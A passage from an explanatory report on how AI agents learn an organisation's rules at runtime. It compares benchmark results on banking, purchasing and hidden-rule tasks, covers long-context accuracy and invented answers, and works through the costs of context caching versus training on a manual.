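| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% | 3 |

The last column shows how much worse each model does when it has to search for the documents. The failures that remain when a model is given the gold documents must have other causes, such as misreading a policy, overlooking how two policies interact or calling a tool incorrectly.

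Those other causes account for most of the failures. Agents that searched the documents with command-line tools failed 80.8% of the tasks on average, and the gold documents lowered this by 13.0 points, or about a sixth. Length is unlikely to explain the rest. The bank's documents average 279 tokens, so 18.6 of them come to only about 5,200 tokens. (Length matters more when models get the whole manual at once. The best result was then about 12%, far below what the same models achieved with gold documents.)

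One task shows how an agent can have the right pages, understand all of them, and still recommend the wrong account. A business owner wants one checking account and one savings account, and reveals the requirements bit by bit. The agent has to narrow the bank's eight business checking accounts and seven business savings accounts to three of each. It then has to choose among those using four notices about promotions, and must check the date because some of the notices have expired.

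Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed attempts and group them by cause. In about 14.5% of failures, the agent mishandled products that affect one another. For example, many agents recommended a savings account that pays a bonus rate to holders of a certain credit card, although another account paid more without any bonus. In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the agent has to raise the limit first because the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. In another 4%, the agent believed a customer's false claim, such as that the bank had approved all of the disputes.

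About 23% of failures involved poor searching or unfounded assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, even though the documents also described bonuses for other accounts.

These are mostly failures to combine rules, and a model trained on this bank's documents might still make them, for example by changing the credit limit and filing the dispute in the wrong order. Training on ordinary banking text could not have supplied the rules, because they differ from what a model would expect of a real bank.

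Other tests in the same series suggest that reading rules at runtime is not in itself the main obstacle. These tests are set in an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and they give the agent most of the rules and tools at the start. According to Shi and colleagues, leading models routinely complete over 80% of the tasks. The models still read each company's policies at runtime, but they have fewer rules to combine and don't have to discover their tools. The comparison is rough because the tasks also differ in other ways.

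Agents often got a task right on one attempt and wrong on another, even when they were given the gold documents and did not need to search. Shi and colleagues ran each task four times. In the best result with search, an agent succeeded on all four attempts for 13.4% of the tasks. With gold documents, the best figure was 26.8%.

### The effort of searching

Models with similar success rates can differ greatly in effort. Using command-line search, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7%. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.5 and ran about 2.3 times as many commands. It also took about nine times as long, although this partly depends on the speed of each company's servers.

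GPT-5.2 loses less accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5 when it has to search for documents instead of being given the gold ones, perhaps because it searches much more. If so, a small loss doesn't mean that searching is easy. A model may avoid much of the loss by using more time and tokens, and a customer on the line would notice the delay.

Agents made about ten searches per task with embeddings, but ran nearly 29 commands with the command line, about half of them text searches. The median turn also took 6.6 seconds longer with the command line. Agents completed more tasks this way, at least when the model was recent and could reason at length. GPT-5.2 without reasoning and two older OpenAI models did not benefit.

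When both models searched the same documents with the same embedding system, Claude Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the gold documents into its context at some point, whereas GPT-5.2 without reasoning brought in 28%. The difference therefore came from the models' queries and how persistently they searched.

Newer models need fewer searches. In a later update, Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks, about 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.2, and used 9.1 searches per task compared with 19.4. It completed 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 wrote more precise queries and kept searching as the conversation changed. When a customer became frustrated, for example, it looked up the bank's procedure for passing a complaint to a person, while weaker models continued with their original plan.

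To make that search, a model has to expect a bank to have such a procedure. GPT-5.5 could have learned this from the many descriptions of customer service in its training data. A model trained without any material on how companies work might not search for the procedure, but none of these runs tested such a model.

Scores have kept rising. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first in late 2026 with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, because the test conditions may differ. Still, the best agents now complete about twice as many tasks as at launch, and they do better with search than any model did in March with the gold documents in its context. The difficulty models had in using those documents was therefore not a fixed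 limit on runtime knowledge.

### A rule that does not resemble the request

An agent can also fail because it never learns that a rule exists. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the software company SAP Signavio, tested this with an assistant that helps employees order goods. The study uses an invented company with nine documents. Five of them contain a total of 11 rules, such as spending limits and restrictions on suppliers, and the other four are irrelevant. In each of ten scenarios, an employee asks for something, and the assistant must either create a correct order or refuse.

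In the RAG version, the system searches once, using the employee's request, and gives the assistant the five best-matching passages. One employee asks for notebooks without naming a cost centre (the department or budget that will pay). The company requires a cost centre for every order, but that rule is in a finance policy that doesn't mention notebooks, so the search misses it. The assistant then creates an order it should have refused.

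Kirchdorfer and colleagues instead propose an "organisational memory". A program splits the documents into individual rules in advance. Each entry records when a rule applies, what it requires and why it exists. Labels link each entry to business activities such as purchasing, so the system can find rules that apply to every purchase whatever the employee asks for. The table shows how often the assistant followed company policy, averaged over four runs of each scenario.

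| Model | No documents | Passages from one search | Organisational memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 70% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 80% | 95% |

The program also recorded one rule too broadly in the organisational memory, so the assistant sometimes refused orders that the company allowed. An error made when a system condenses its documents can affect every later task.

The study was small, the researchers were testing their own design, and the comparison put RAG at a disadvantage. An agent that could search again might have looked for general rules about orders. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also chose not to put all nine documents in the context, because a real company has far too many for that, but doing so might have worked well with only nine.

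The missed rule still illustrates one way that knowledge learned in training helps a model read documents. Someone who has worked in purchasing would expect a company to ask which budget a purchase will come from, and would look for the rule without being told to. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had presumably read a lot about purchasing in training, but the single automatic search gave them no chance to use that knowledge to look further. A model without that background would have had less reason to search again, even if it could.

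### Rules that no document states

The purchasing rules were written down, but many organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has recorded or that appears only in an offhand remark. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out this knowledge from a company's records.

Gruenbaum and colleagues invented a company that sells financial technology. It has 250 customers and thousands of sales records, support tickets and recorded calls, spread across simulated versions of ordinary business software. In September 2026, they ran six models on eight questions. Each model answered every question three times in each of two agent programs, only one of which could run code.

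In one question, the agent must work out what discount the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics for poor service. The contract record lists 0%. But near the end of the contract, a salesperson promised on a call to take off five percentage points for every month in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15 points. The discount would run from the first such month. The agent has to find this promise among the calls and then check the tickets. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20 points, so the limit applies. The company owes 15% for ten months, from December 2023 to the end of the contract. An answer counts only if the percentage, the starting month and the number of months are all correct.

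The agents gave the right answer in 54 of 144 runs on the four questions that depend on a spoken remark. They succeeded in 1 of 72 runs on two other questions, which required them to recognise the right record from dates and other small signs. One asks which of several renewal offers a customer signed. Each offer gives an expiry date for its price, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. The other asks which engineer has the most open tasks on the company's development plan. The company keeps two versions of the plan, and it stopped updating the older one when work moved to the new one.

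| What reveals the hidden rule | Questions | All agents | Claude Fable 5.1, without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 | 12 of 12 |
| The results in an old sales report | 1 | 12 of 36 | 3 of 3 |
| A field that names the authoritative system | 1 | 7 of 36 | 3 of 3 |
| Dates and other small signs in the records | 2 | 1 of 72 | 0 of 6 |

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 without code, answered correctly in every run as long as something stated or named what it should rely on. The only correct answer to either of the last two questions came from GPT-5.6 Luna, and it may have been luck, because it was Luna's only correct answer in 48 runs.

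Lack of effort or computing tools alone does not explain why the models failed these two questions. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, its score on 27 ordinary questions about the same company rose from 8 to 24, because code can read and sort thousands of records. On the eight questions with hidden rules, it scored 12 of 24 with code and 13 without. The agents built on the two strongest models made fewer tool calls on the two hardest questions than on any of the others and never declined to answer, so they seem to have stopped once they found a plausible record.

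The question about the sales report suggests that the strongest models can infer an unstated rule when they know one exists. The report lists a salesperson's deals and how much of each the company expects to receive, but not how those amounts were calculated. The agent has to infer the method from the amounts and apply it to current records. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 12 of their runs, while the other four models never did. However, this question includes an instruction to use the report's method, whereas the question about open tasks includes no hint that the company has two versions of its plan.

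An experienced employee would know about the move to the new plan, and a model trained on the company's internal messages might have learned about it too. General business knowledge was evidently not enough, since all of these models had some. They lacked either a specific fact about this company or the habit of checking whether a record is current.

The results come from one generated company, and nobody measured how well people do on the same questions. The remarks on the calls are also artificial. Each one comes at the very end of a conversation about something else and uses the same wording in every company the benchmark generates, so a model could learn to recognise it.

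Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks. They suggest writing these facts down for the agents, but have not yet tested this. Kirchdorfer and colleagues' results make it plausible that such notes would help. If so, the difficulty would last only until a person or another agent had recorded the facts.

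## How accuracy changes as the input grows longer

The agents that Shi and colleagues tested did far worse with the invented bank's whole manual than with only the gold documents, even though the whole manual fits into the newest models' context windows. A model's reasoning may get worse long before its input reaches the advertised limit. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites RULER, a 2024 test in which most models' usable length rarely exceeded half of the advertised window.

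### Finding one sentence and combining many

Researchers first tested long inputs by hiding a single sentence in unrelated text and asking the model about it. The model needs only that sentence, however long the text grows. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares this test with two tasks in which the model needs more information as the text grows. In OOLONG, the text is a long list of short questions. The model has to work out the type of each question and then answer something about the whole list, so the answer depends on nearly every line. In a variant called OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines.

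GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that accepts up to 272,000 tokens, still did well at finding the single sentence as the text grew. It scored 44% on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens of text, and 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs with only 32,000.

Learning how an institution works is more like the second and third tasks than the first. The fee for replacing a card is in one sentence, but checking whether two rules conflict requires reading both, and the bank's 698 documents form 243,253 pairs. An experienced employee knows which of these pairs matter. A model that can find any sentence in the manual may not be able to identify them, so a high score on planted sentences is weak evidence that it understands the bank.

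### Gradual declines and sudden drops

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Their tasks include finding eight related passages, totalling scattered facts, following links through a graph, answering questions from documents, and learning to classify items from labelled examples. For each task, they averaged the score $s(\ell)$ over the tested lengths $\ell_0, \dots, \ell_n$:

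$$\frac{1}{\ell_n-\ell_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

Each length is double the one before, so the range from 512,000 to 1 million tokens gets about half the weight. The overall score combines these averages with results on two sets of realistic questions, which the researchers left at their original lengths.

Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least (8.5%), and GLM-4.7, running without written reasoning, lost the most (60.5%). These figures understate the decline because the realistic questions contribute the same score to both ranges. On the three most basic tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 13%.

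Some models declined gradually. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost between 5 and 15 points as the input grew from 128,000 tokens to 1 million. Others dropped suddenly when the input doubled from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0. But the researchers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's context window, so the model may never have received the answer. A sudden drop can therefore mean that the text no longer fitted, that the model read it badly, or both.

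The decline also depended on the task. On the eight related passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 up to 128,000 tokens but 49.7 over the full range. When learning from labelled examples, it averaged 98.3 over the full range. GPT-5.2 showed the same contrast. A long list of examples repeats the same lesson, so a model can miss some without much harm, whereas each planted passage matters. An institution's documents contain both kinds of material, since they repeat common practices throughout but may mention an exception only once.

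Models that reason in writing seemed to lose less accuracy. Eleven of the fifteen lost less than 25% of their overall score, while the models that don't reason in writing lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. However, Huang and colleagues ran three of the models with and without written reasoning, which is a fairer comparison. The table gives their overall scores for the two ranges and the share lost.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
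|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.0 → 54.4 (23%) | 63.1 → 50.6 (20%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 → 47.1 (27%) | 60.1 → 40.6 (32%) |
| GLM-5 | 64.3 → 44.3 (31%) | 49.5 → 37.3 (25%) |

Reasoning raised every score, but as the input grew longer, two of the three models lost a larger share of their score with reasoning than without it. So the smaller decline seen in reasoning models in general may be due more to other differences between the models than to the reasoning itself.

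### Invented answers in long documents

A model that misses a rule might report that it can't find one, or it might make one up. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often 35 open-weight models answered correctly and how often they made things up, using 172 billion tokens in total. A program filled a database with invented facts and then generated documents from it, so Roig knew every correct answer. Some questions needed one document and others several. A third kind was about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out, so any specific answer was made up.

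Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower. The largest loss was 28.3 points, and the only model to improve was a very small one that answered few questions correctly at either length. Roig also tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and the table shows four of them.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Accuracy, 200K | Invented answers, 32K | Invented answers, 200K |
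|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 12.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 71.6% |

At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers to more than 10% of the unanswerable questions, even at its best settings. GLM 4.6 invented answers to nearly three-quarters of them. An agent that makes this mistake when reading a bank's manual could act on a rule that doesn't exist. Finding facts and avoiding made-up answers were separate abilities. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones.

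Accuracy fell most on questions that needed several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B lost about 11 points on single-document questions and 32 on those that combined documents. Roig lengthened the inputs by adding documents, which gave the models more to combine as well as more to read, so length isn't the only possible cause. The models were also open-weight and from before March 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's best models.

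### When the task itself is in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied the position of the task instead. They placed school mathematics problems either in the middle or at the end of filler text, which was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without answers, or ordinary prose.

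When the problem to be solved was placed among 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. With ordinary prose as the filler, it did slightly better in the middle. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models could evidently solve the problem but often answered a different one. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within 4 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

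Newer models have partly overcome this. Three of the four stayed within 6 points of their end-position accuracy when the problem was surrounded by 64,000 tokens of solved problems. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four still lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested. Each result is based on only 50 problems, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop from 96% to 8% is weaker evidence about reading a manual than its size suggests, because a customer's request normally comes after the manual, so the model knows which question to answer. The result matters more for an agent whose context fills with past cases that resemble the current one. After handling forty disputes, for example, it could apply the deadline from one of them to the current customer.

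### Is length the cause?

Two papers from October 2026 examine other possible causes of these failures. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. "Retrieval" here refers to the search program that picks passages for the model, not the model's own ability to find things in its context. With ten passages per question, the program found at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%.

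GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those ten passages. It answered 86% correctly when its context held all the right articles and 20 irrelevant ones, roughly 60,000 tokens in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained 34 points from the same change. The comparison favours the long context, which was certain to include the right articles, while the search program had to find them among 609. In a second test, both methods drew on the same eleven scientific papers. All five models still scored higher with the full text, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tests were small, with 50 questions each for these models.

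The same paper also gives evidence that models have trouble using what they read. In one test, a long book includes two useful sentences, for example that Stuart is vegan and that brandade contains fish. The model must say who cannot eat brandade and cite the lines it used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first kind of sentence 65% of the time and the second only 21%. It may not have needed the second, since it could have learned in training that brandade contains fish. But accuracy generally fell when the researchers replaced the second sentence with one that contradicted common knowledge. Banerjee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, which found that longer inputs reduce accuracy even when retrieval is perfect.

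Qin and colleagues removed the search program altogether. They gave four models the full text for 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and measured three properties of each question. If the text has $L$ tokens, the evidence takes up $S$ of them, and the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last is $H$, then

$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H-S}{L-S}.$$

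The third property, depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose answering a customer's question requires comparing two 300-token rules at opposite ends of a 100,000-token stretch of the bank's manual. The scope is 0.3% and the dispersion is 0.51. The depth is two, because the model can look up the rules in either order but needs both before it can compare them.

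The researchers then estimated how much the score changes when one property moves from the lower to the upper quartile for its source and the others stay fixed. The score fell by 2.1 percentage points with greater scope, 1.6 with greater depth and 1.1 with greater dispersion. It fell by 1.7 points with greater length, so length still had an effect of its own, which was 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 when it was scattered. These are small differences within sets of similar questions, and they are correlations, because the researchers did not rewrite the same question to be longer or deeper.

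Both papers show that a question becomes harder when its evidence is spread out, and that token counts alone predict performance poorly. They disagree about where the difficulty arises. Banerjee and colleagues place most of it before the model starts reading, but Qin and colleagues' models did worse on broad, scattered or multi-step questions even when they had the whole text. The two papers can both be right, since a search program can miss a rule and a model can fail to combine the rules it has. Longer input can still lower scores when the amount of evidence stays the same. In *ATLAS*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by more than 35 points as the text around the planted passages grew, although the number of passages stayed at eight.

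### Ways round the window

The most common way to handle more text than the window holds is to summarise along the way, which developers call compaction. When the window is nearly full, the agent summarises what it has read, and the system replaces the original text with the summary. The agent then continues reading, and the process repeats as needed. The agent has to choose what to keep before it is clear which details will be needed. If it summarises a page on card disputes as "explains how to file a dispute", it loses the fact that a pending dispute blocks a higher credit limit.

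Keeping the text and notes in files avoids some of this loss. The agent opens or searches the files as needed, writes down what it learns, and rereads its notes after the window is cleared. OpenAI introduced a version of this with GPT-6 Astra in its coding tool Codex, because each compaction can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can also search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. The text and notes remain available, but the agent has to think to look for them, and everything it opens still takes up space in the window.

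Recursive Language Models go further by keeping the text out of the model's context from the start:

1. The system stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to look at samples, search for words or split the text into pieces.
3. That code can call a language model on each piece and store the answers in new variables.
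4. The system shows the model only the beginning of anything the code prints, so the context stays short.
5. The model writes more code in response, until it has put a final answer in a designated variable.

An ordinary agent can also ask other models for help, but it has to write out each request, which limits it to a few. With code, a model can make a request for every line of a text, or every pair of lines, in a single loop. For example, to look for conflicts in the bank's manual, the model could have a helper extract the rules from each of the 698 documents. It could then group the rules by product and send every pair within a group to another helper.

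The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5 with several of these methods. The code questions are about large collections of software, and each research question comes with 1,000 documents.

| Method | Code questions (23K–4.2M tokens) | Research questions (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
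| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, without helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of helpers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the answer depends on a few documents, storing the text in a file works as well as the recursive method, even with millions of tokens. The recursive method is far better when the answer depends on every pair of lines. The texts in that test were only about an eighth the size of GPT-5's context window, so the method helps with combining information as well as with handling long inputs. Summarising didn't help at all in that test, though Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries to save money.

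The recursive method also has weaknesses. Each helper sees only the piece it receives, so the method misses connections between pieces unless the code brings them together. When the model first divided the task poorly, it often reached a wrong answer, and some runs became very expensive as the model struggled. Without helpers, the model fell back on matching keywords and did worse on OOLONG than GPT-5 did by reading the list directly. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, often wrote faulty code, and its OOLONG score fell from 48 to 26 when its helpers could call their own helpers.

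Training can reduce some of these problems. After training on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model improved by a median of 28% across the four tests and made fewer mistakes in its code.

### The newest models

The advertised limit has stayed at around a million tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 922,000. The model now finds things well across nearly all of that window. AI blogger Simon Willison reports that it scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with 512,000 to 1 million. In *ATLAS*, GPT-5.2 had averaged 47.3 over the full range on what appears to be the same test.

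Models still get worse at reasoning in several steps as the input grows longer. Agentpedia, a site that summarises Anthropic's report on its models, gives results for GraphWalks, a test in which the input is a long list of links between points. When Claude Mythos 5 had to follow links outward for several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. When it only had to list the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at 1 million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 for several steps and 83.3 for one at that length. The two tasks use the same kind of text, so the gap between their scores supports Qin and colleagues' claim that depth makes a question harder.

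How a system manages its context can matter as much as the size of its context window. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, in the standard software, and 99.9% in software that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long sessions. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but a model that has to work out new rules benefits from keeping what it has already worked out.

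For a single institution the size of the invented bank, the context window is no longer much of an obstacle to finding a rule, but long input still lowers accuracy when an answer takes several dependent steps. When the text doesn't fit in the window, the result depends on how well the model judges what to keep and which pieces belong together. A model without a background in banking might leave the rule about pending disputes out of its notes.

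## The cost of acquiring knowledge at runtime and of keeping it

Having to look up a bank's rules adds to the cost of running an agent, because the agent must search, process the text, hold the results in memory, and take extra steps to decide what to read next.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a web search at one cent and an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Suppose it makes ten searches to learn how banks handle disputes and opens one page after each. The searches cost 10 cents. The agent sends the model its whole context again after every step, so the model processes the first page ten times, the second nine times, and so on. This adds up to 137,500 input tokens, which cost 55 cents, compared with 25,000 tokens and 10 cents if it processed each page once. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of queries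 and reasoning, those cost 20 cents, and the total is about 85 cents.

Other providers charge similar prices. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same price for a search, and Google charges 1.4 cents after a free monthly allowance. The delay is harder to price. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to reach a similar success rate.

### The memory a manual takes up

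While a model works, the system has to hold the key-value cache for everything in the context, usually in the scarce fast memory of the chip that runs the model. Its size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times T$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the length of each head's vectors, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. In many models several attention heads share one key-value head, which keeps $H$ small.

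Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with vectors of length 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. That gives

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token},$$

or about 131 KB. The invented bank's manual has 194,562 tokens, so its cache would take up 25.5 GB, while the model's own weights need only 16 GB. (Llama 3.1 8B accepts only about 128,000 tokens, so the example needs a model of the same shape with a longer window.) The same manual saved as plain text, at roughly four bytes per token, is less than 1 MB.

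Every user with a different context needs a separate cache. *MosaicKV* (2026) puts the caches for eight simultaneous 128,000-token requests to this model at 128 GB in total. Long contexts also slow generation. Attention took up 84.7% of the time between one token and the next with a context of 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% with a million.

Newer designs need much less memory. The table applies the formula to the manual, using model specifications from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), *KV-LTM* (2026) and *Minima-KV* (2026).

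| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 819,200 | 159 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 | 63.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 25.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 12.8 GB |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 8,064 | 1.6 GB |

Qwen3.6-27B keeps a growing cache in only 16 of its 64 layers. The others hold a fixed-size state, which the table leaves out. Kimi-Linear also holds a fixed-size state in 20 of its 27 layers, and each of the other seven stores one compressed vector per token, shared by all the heads. Storing each number in one byte rather than two also cuts the cache in half.

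### Reusing a stored cache

A provider can keep the cache after a request and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same text. Customers pay a little more than usual the first time and much less afterwards. The table shows approximate costs for the bank's manual in late 2026, assuming every model splits the manual into the same number of tokens.

| Model | Reading it afresh | Storing the cache | Each reuse |
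|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.78 | $0.97 for 5 minutes, $1.56 for an hour | $0.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.56 | $1.95 for 30 minutes, $3.89 for 12 hours | $0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.15 | $0.10 an hour on top of the first reading | $0.01 |

The Claude and GPT storage prices include the first reading. If Claude Opus 5.5 needs ten requests to help one customer, with the whole manual in context each time, the manual costs $7.78 without a stored cache and $1.32 with one. The next customer adds 39 cents if the cache has not expired.

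A stored cache saves money only if people use it often enough. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, one reuse saves about as much as 80 minutes of storage cost, so the cache is worth keeping only if requests come at least that often. A busy bank would easily send enough requests, but someone who asks about the bank once a day would pay less by having the model read the manual again each time.

These prices have been falling. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the price of rereading processed text by 75% in September. That brought it to $0.25 per million tokens on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 for the model that followed in November.

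Reading less saves even more. A typical task at the invented bank depends on about 5,200 tokens of documents, which cost 2 cents to read once with Claude Opus 5.5. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) compares loading 10,000 facts into every prompt with retrieving only the ten most relevant. At 1,000 queries a day, loading all the facts costs $141,000 a year and retrieval costs $456. The first figure is higher than it needs to be, because it charges full price for every fact on every query. If rereading cost 5% of the normal price, as it does with Claude Opus 5.5, loading all the facts would cost about $7,000 a year, still 15 times as much as retrieval.

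Building an index for retrieval adds a small cost. *Scan or Index?* (2026) finds that, from the sixth question on, indexing a book once is cheaper than scanning all of it for each question. For a search agent working with a large collection, *AtlasNav* (2026) reports that reusable preparation costing 128 yuan paid for itself after 151 queries, or after 469 when compared with a more efficient rival. The 128 yuan does not cover all of the preparation.

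### When training becomes cheaper

Putting the manual into the weights has a large cost once and then saves the cost of reading at every use. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the general rule for such choices, which is to divide the one-time cost by the saving per use. Let the manual have $T$ tokens and let the model train on it $E$ times, at a price of $p_{\text{train}}$ per token. Without training, each use requires reading $R$ tokens at a price of $p_{\text{read}}$. Training is then cheaper after

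$$N^* = \frac{E\,T\,p_{\text{train}}}{R\,p_{\text{read}}}$$

uses. If the model would otherwise read the whole manual every time, $R$ equals $T$ and the length of the manual cancels out.

OpenAI still lists a price for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an older model, but no longer offers the service to new users. Training costs $25 per million tokens. Using the fine-tuned model costs $3 per million input tokens, or $0.75 per million for stored text. The calculation uses these rates for both routes.

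The number of passes is harder to choose. In Chlon and Huang's test, 16 passes were enough for GPT-2 to continue a passage well, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to store facts at full capacity. The table shows the break-even point for both numbers, counting each request to the model as one use.

| What the model would otherwise read | 16 passes ($78) | 1,000 passes ($4,864) |
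|---|---|---|
| The whole manual, afresh | 130 uses | 8,300 uses |
| The whole manual, from a stored cache | 530 uses | 33,000 uses |
| Only the 5,200 tokens it needs | 5,000 uses | 310,000 uses |

A bank with 1,000 customers a day and ten requests per customer would reach even the highest of these figures in a month, but someone who needed to deal with the bank only once would not reach any of them.

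The calculation assumes that the trained model does as well without the documents as the other model does with them, and that the manual never changes. Both assumptions favour training. Even after training on 4 billion words, Lin and colleagues' model still did much worse on financial documents from memory, and a bank that changes its promotions every month would have to keep retraining its model. But the calculation leaves out the searches and the reasoning about what to read, which make the runtime route more expensive. It also leaves out the cost of storing the cache and of writing varied training text.

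In pretraining, by contrast, the developer pays once for a subject and spreads the cost over every user of the model. By a common estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. Learning a text through 1,000 exposures therefore takes about as much computation as reading it 3,000 times. A popular model would quickly exceed that number of readings for a subject like banking. Excluding the subject saves the developer the cost of training, but the people who need it then pay at each use. Runtime knowledge is therefore more expensive only when it is used heavily.

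### Enterprise agents with and without documentation

Reading also takes effort that an agent could have spent on the task. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in three business programs: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (accounts, stock and orders). The researchers work for ServiceNow. Their agents wrote commands that dealt directly with each program, and ran with and without a local copy of its official documentation. The table gives success rates and the cost per task.

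| | Sonnet 4.6, without | Sonnet 4.6, with | Opus 4.6, without | Opus 4.6, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
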